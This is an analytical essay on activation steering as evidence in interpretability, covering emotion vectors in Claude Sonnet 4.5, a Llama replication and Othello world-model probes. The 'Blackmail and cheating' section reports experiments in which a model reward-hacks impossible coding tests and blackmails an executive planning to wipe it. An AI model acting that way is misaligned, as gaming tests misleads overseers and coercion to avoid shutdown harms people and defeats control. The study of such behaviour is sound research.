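Steering can still test things that swapping cannot. A swap can insert only values that occur in some available input, whereas steering can test intermediate values or increase in strength until the response changes. A swap can also fail because the chosen inputs hardly differ along the direction, even though the model uses it on other inputs. Steering in both directions at the natural scale can then help identify which inputs to try next.

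## How strong are the best positive cases?

Two studies combine steering with other kinds of evidence. A study of emotion vectors in a commercial language model uses the model's unsteered activations to predict what steering will do. A study of a small network trained on the board game Othello predicts which moves should become legal after each edit.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

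One test of whether the vectors respond to meaning, and not just to emotional words, changed only one number in a prompt. A user reports feeling great after taking either 1000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol or 8000 mg, which is life-threatening, and asks for more. In early layers, the reading along the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference between the two prompts. In later layers it was higher for the overdose, especially at the colon just before the model's reply. The direction is therefore not dormant, and its reading changes in a way that fits the label "terrified".

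The researchers then asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and turned the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, an option rated d points above another wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning 76% of the time. They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the readings at the words describing it. Across the activities, readings along "blissful" correlated with Elo at 0.71, and readings along "hostile" at −0.74.

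Next, they steered the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. An activity that the model had chosen half the time would now win 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, those whose readings correlated more positively with Elo without steering also tended to raise Elo more when added (r = 0.85).

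A direct push on the output can't easily explain these shifts. Each activity appeared as both option A and option B, so favouring one letter would not raise its score. The edit was also made at the activity's words, and the model answered at a later token, so attention had to carry the effect between them. Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although readings tracked preferences about equally well at every layer tested. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers read the emotion attached to each option.

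The correlation of 0.85 could arise even if the model uses only one quantity, such as how pleasant something is, rather than 35 separate emotion variables. If each emotion vector contained a different amount of that quantity, vectors with more of it would track preferences more closely and also steer them more strongly, so all 35 points would lie near a line. The researchers found a correlation of 0.76 between how positive an emotion is and how well its readings tracked preferences, and they attribute much of the relationship to this. The shared quantity might not be emotional. The unsafe activities had some of the lowest Elo scores and many of the highest "hostile" readings, so a direction for harmfulness could produce a similar pattern.

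### Doses far beyond the natural range

The preference experiment used a steering strength of 0.5, or half the average length of an activation. Without steering, readings along "blissful" ranged from −0.019, for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack, to 0.038, for brainstorming without constraints. If these are cosine similarities, like other readings in the study, they are also fractions of the activation's length and can be compared with the steering strength. In that case, the steering strength was about nine times the whole range across the 64 activities, or 40 standard deviations. The researchers applied it at several layers.

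At such steering strengths, the model began to lose track of what the activity was. With "blissful" steering at a strength of 0.3, it described helping someone defraud elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Part of the 212-point rise may therefore come from the model failing to recognise unpleasant activities, and the figure is weak evidence of how much ordinary differences in emotion affect its choices.

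The experiments on misbehaviour used steering strengths from −0.1 to 0.1. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026), which repeats part of the study on another model, gives a range of about −0.08 to 0.08 for Claude's readings for four emotions on the changed-number prompts. A strength of 0.05 is therefore similar in size to natural differences between prompts. However, steering adds the same amount at every token, while natural readings vary with the text.

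### Blackmail and cheating

In one set of experiments, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat, and researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. In another set, the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that an executive who was about to wipe it was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The blackmail experiments used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The table gives the rates of reward hacking in one coding task and blackmail in one scenario, at a steering strength of 0.05.

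| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Each vector moved the behaviour in both directions from a single baseline, so a trigger that works in only one direction cannot explain the results. Across all seven coding tasks, the "desperate" vector raised cheating from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at 0.1. The "calm" vector lowered it from about 65% to 10% over the same range.

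Some of the other curves were not monotone. The blackmail rate peaked at an "angry" strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage and so did not count as blackmail. Subtracting "calm" at a strength of 0.1 often had the same result. The blackmail rate understates the effect of steering here because the behaviour became more extreme than blackmail.

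The blackmail results are more specific to particular emotions than the preference results. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant does not explain the effect. Sofroniew and colleagues also built vectors for emotions that a speaker has reason to feel but does not show, and these had little or no effect on blackmail. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful further control.

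Steering could still change behaviour indirectly, through the text the model writes. The "desperate" vector directly makes words such as "urgent" more likely, and a model that has written several frantic sentences may then act in keeping with them. The reasoning in the steered blackmail transcripts did become frantic. But in one coding transcript, adding the vector led to cheating without any visible sign of emotion, so the effect does not seem to require emotional language.

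When the researchers built vectors from dialogues instead of stories, the two sets of readings mostly agreed, with an average R² of 0.66, but agreement was much lower for "calm". The direction that had large effects on blackmail and cheating may therefore be one of several that could reasonably be called "calm".

Unsteered runs provide some evidence. The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and sampled 50 responses to each. Versions tended to produce more blackmail when "desperate" readings were higher and "calm" readings were lower before the response began. But six prompts can differ in many other ways that affect blackmail.

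The study doesn't test what happens when the natural variation in a reading is removed or swapped between inputs. A researcher could hold the "desperate" reading at its average while the model works on the impossible coding tasks. If the model uses that reading, repeated failures should then have less effect on whether it cheats. A researcher could also copy the "terrified" reading from the 8000 mg prompt into the 1000 mg prompt and see whether the model starts warning of an overdose. The study shows that the directions are readable and steer behaviour, and it gives good but incomplete evidence that the effects are specific. Without such tests, it is plausible but not established that the model uses these directions.

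### A replication with the opposite sign

Hong repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, again using 171 emotions and 1,200 stories for each. The results that did not involve steering largely carried over. Of 24 trends on the changed-number prompts, 19 went in the expected direction, and readings along "hostile" correlated with Elo at −0.71.

The steering results from Claude did not carry over. Adding the "content" vector lowered the Elo scores of the steered activities by 4.6 points, and adding the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7. Only three of 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction, and the correlation was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong takes the size of this correlation as evidence of strong causal structure, but the sign should have been positive if the model treated these directions according to their meaning.

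The shifts were also tiny. Losing 4.6 points lowers an activity's chance of winning an even choice from 50% to 49.3%. Hong attributes this to Llama's narrower range of Elo scores, which is 3.6 times smaller than Claude's according to the report. But that figure compares Llama's averages for whole categories with Claude's scores for single activities. Llama's scores for single activities ran from about 400 to 1,600, roughly half of Claude's range, while its steering effects were more than 40 times smaller than Claude's.

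Hong argues that the sign reversed because positive emotions made Llama reject harmful activities more strongly than they made it favour helpful ones. In an earlier version with fewer categories of activity, all ten vectors tested had moved preferences as expected. The results may also differ from the original study's because Hong steered only a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Claude's preferences responded strongly only in the middle layers, and the original study steered several of them. The replication therefore leaves open whether Llama has a usable emotion variable, but it shows that readings can track preferences closely even when steering along the same directions fails.

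### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the state of many squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they excluded from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so memorising games does not explain its accuracy.

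A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while a linear probe's error never fell below 20%. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activation until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves and counted the wrong and missing ones.

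In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the simpler edit of adding a fixed vector for the changed square at each layer worked just as well.

| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear probe, boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
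| Fixed vector, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Fixed vector, emptying a square | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Fixed vector, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

This is much stronger evidence than a behaviour that rises and falls with steering strength. Changing the same disc makes different moves legal on different boards, so a vector that always favoured the same moves would fail. The error count also covers every legal move, which would expose most side effects. The same logic applies to the state-tracking experiment, where an edited sign had to combine correctly with whichever move came next.

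### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish black discs from white ones. It failed, and they concluded that the network stores the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, and it was right up to 99.6% of the time.

Suppose the network stores whether a disc belongs to the current player along a direction, with a reading of 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then has a reading of 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc has the reverse. Averaged equally over both players' turns, both colours have a reading of 0, so a difference of means for colour would miss this direction. Steering towards 1 would make a disc black on Black's turns and white on White's. A researcher who looked only for colour could easily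 conclude that no linear variable existed.

The edits alone do not show that the variable is linear, since the nonlinear method worked equally well. The accuracy of the linear probe is better evidence, and so is the success of one fixed vector per change across many boards. Nanda and colleagues also traced some of the information to attention heads in the first layer, which record which squares players have used. The output of these heads points almost opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. The evidence therefore includes components that write the variable in normal runs, as it does for the name-order direction in GPT-2.

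### When the moves come before the board

The edits usually had to cover several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the original disc after the first edit. That layer may have drawn on activations at earlier tokens, which still carry information about the original board, so the result is not necessarily evidence against the variable. But repeated edits could hold the network in a state that no game produces. The error counts do not show how large the edits are relative to the natural difference in activations between two boards that differ in one square.

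A more serious problem appears in the second half of the game. If the network computes its moves from the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves appeared first. This was true even when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. Steering still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors per board. This shows that the network can compute legal moves from these directions, but late in the game it may often compute them another way. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several circuits, or that early layers compute a rough answer that later layers refine using the board.

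Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. The models learned similar features of the board, which Yuan and Søgaard matched to the actual layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the original finding was peculiar to one small network. But it is stronger evidence that models represent the board than that later layers use that representation.

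This case also lacks a test that removes or swaps natural values. A researcher could set the reading for one square to its average and check whether the network makes mistakes only on moves that depend on that square. Swapping in the reading from another game would keep the edit at its natural size. Both tests should treat early and late positions separately. The existing evidence that the network uses a linear variable is strong for the first half of the game. For the second half, these tests could show whether the network depends on these readings or only responds when someone edits them.
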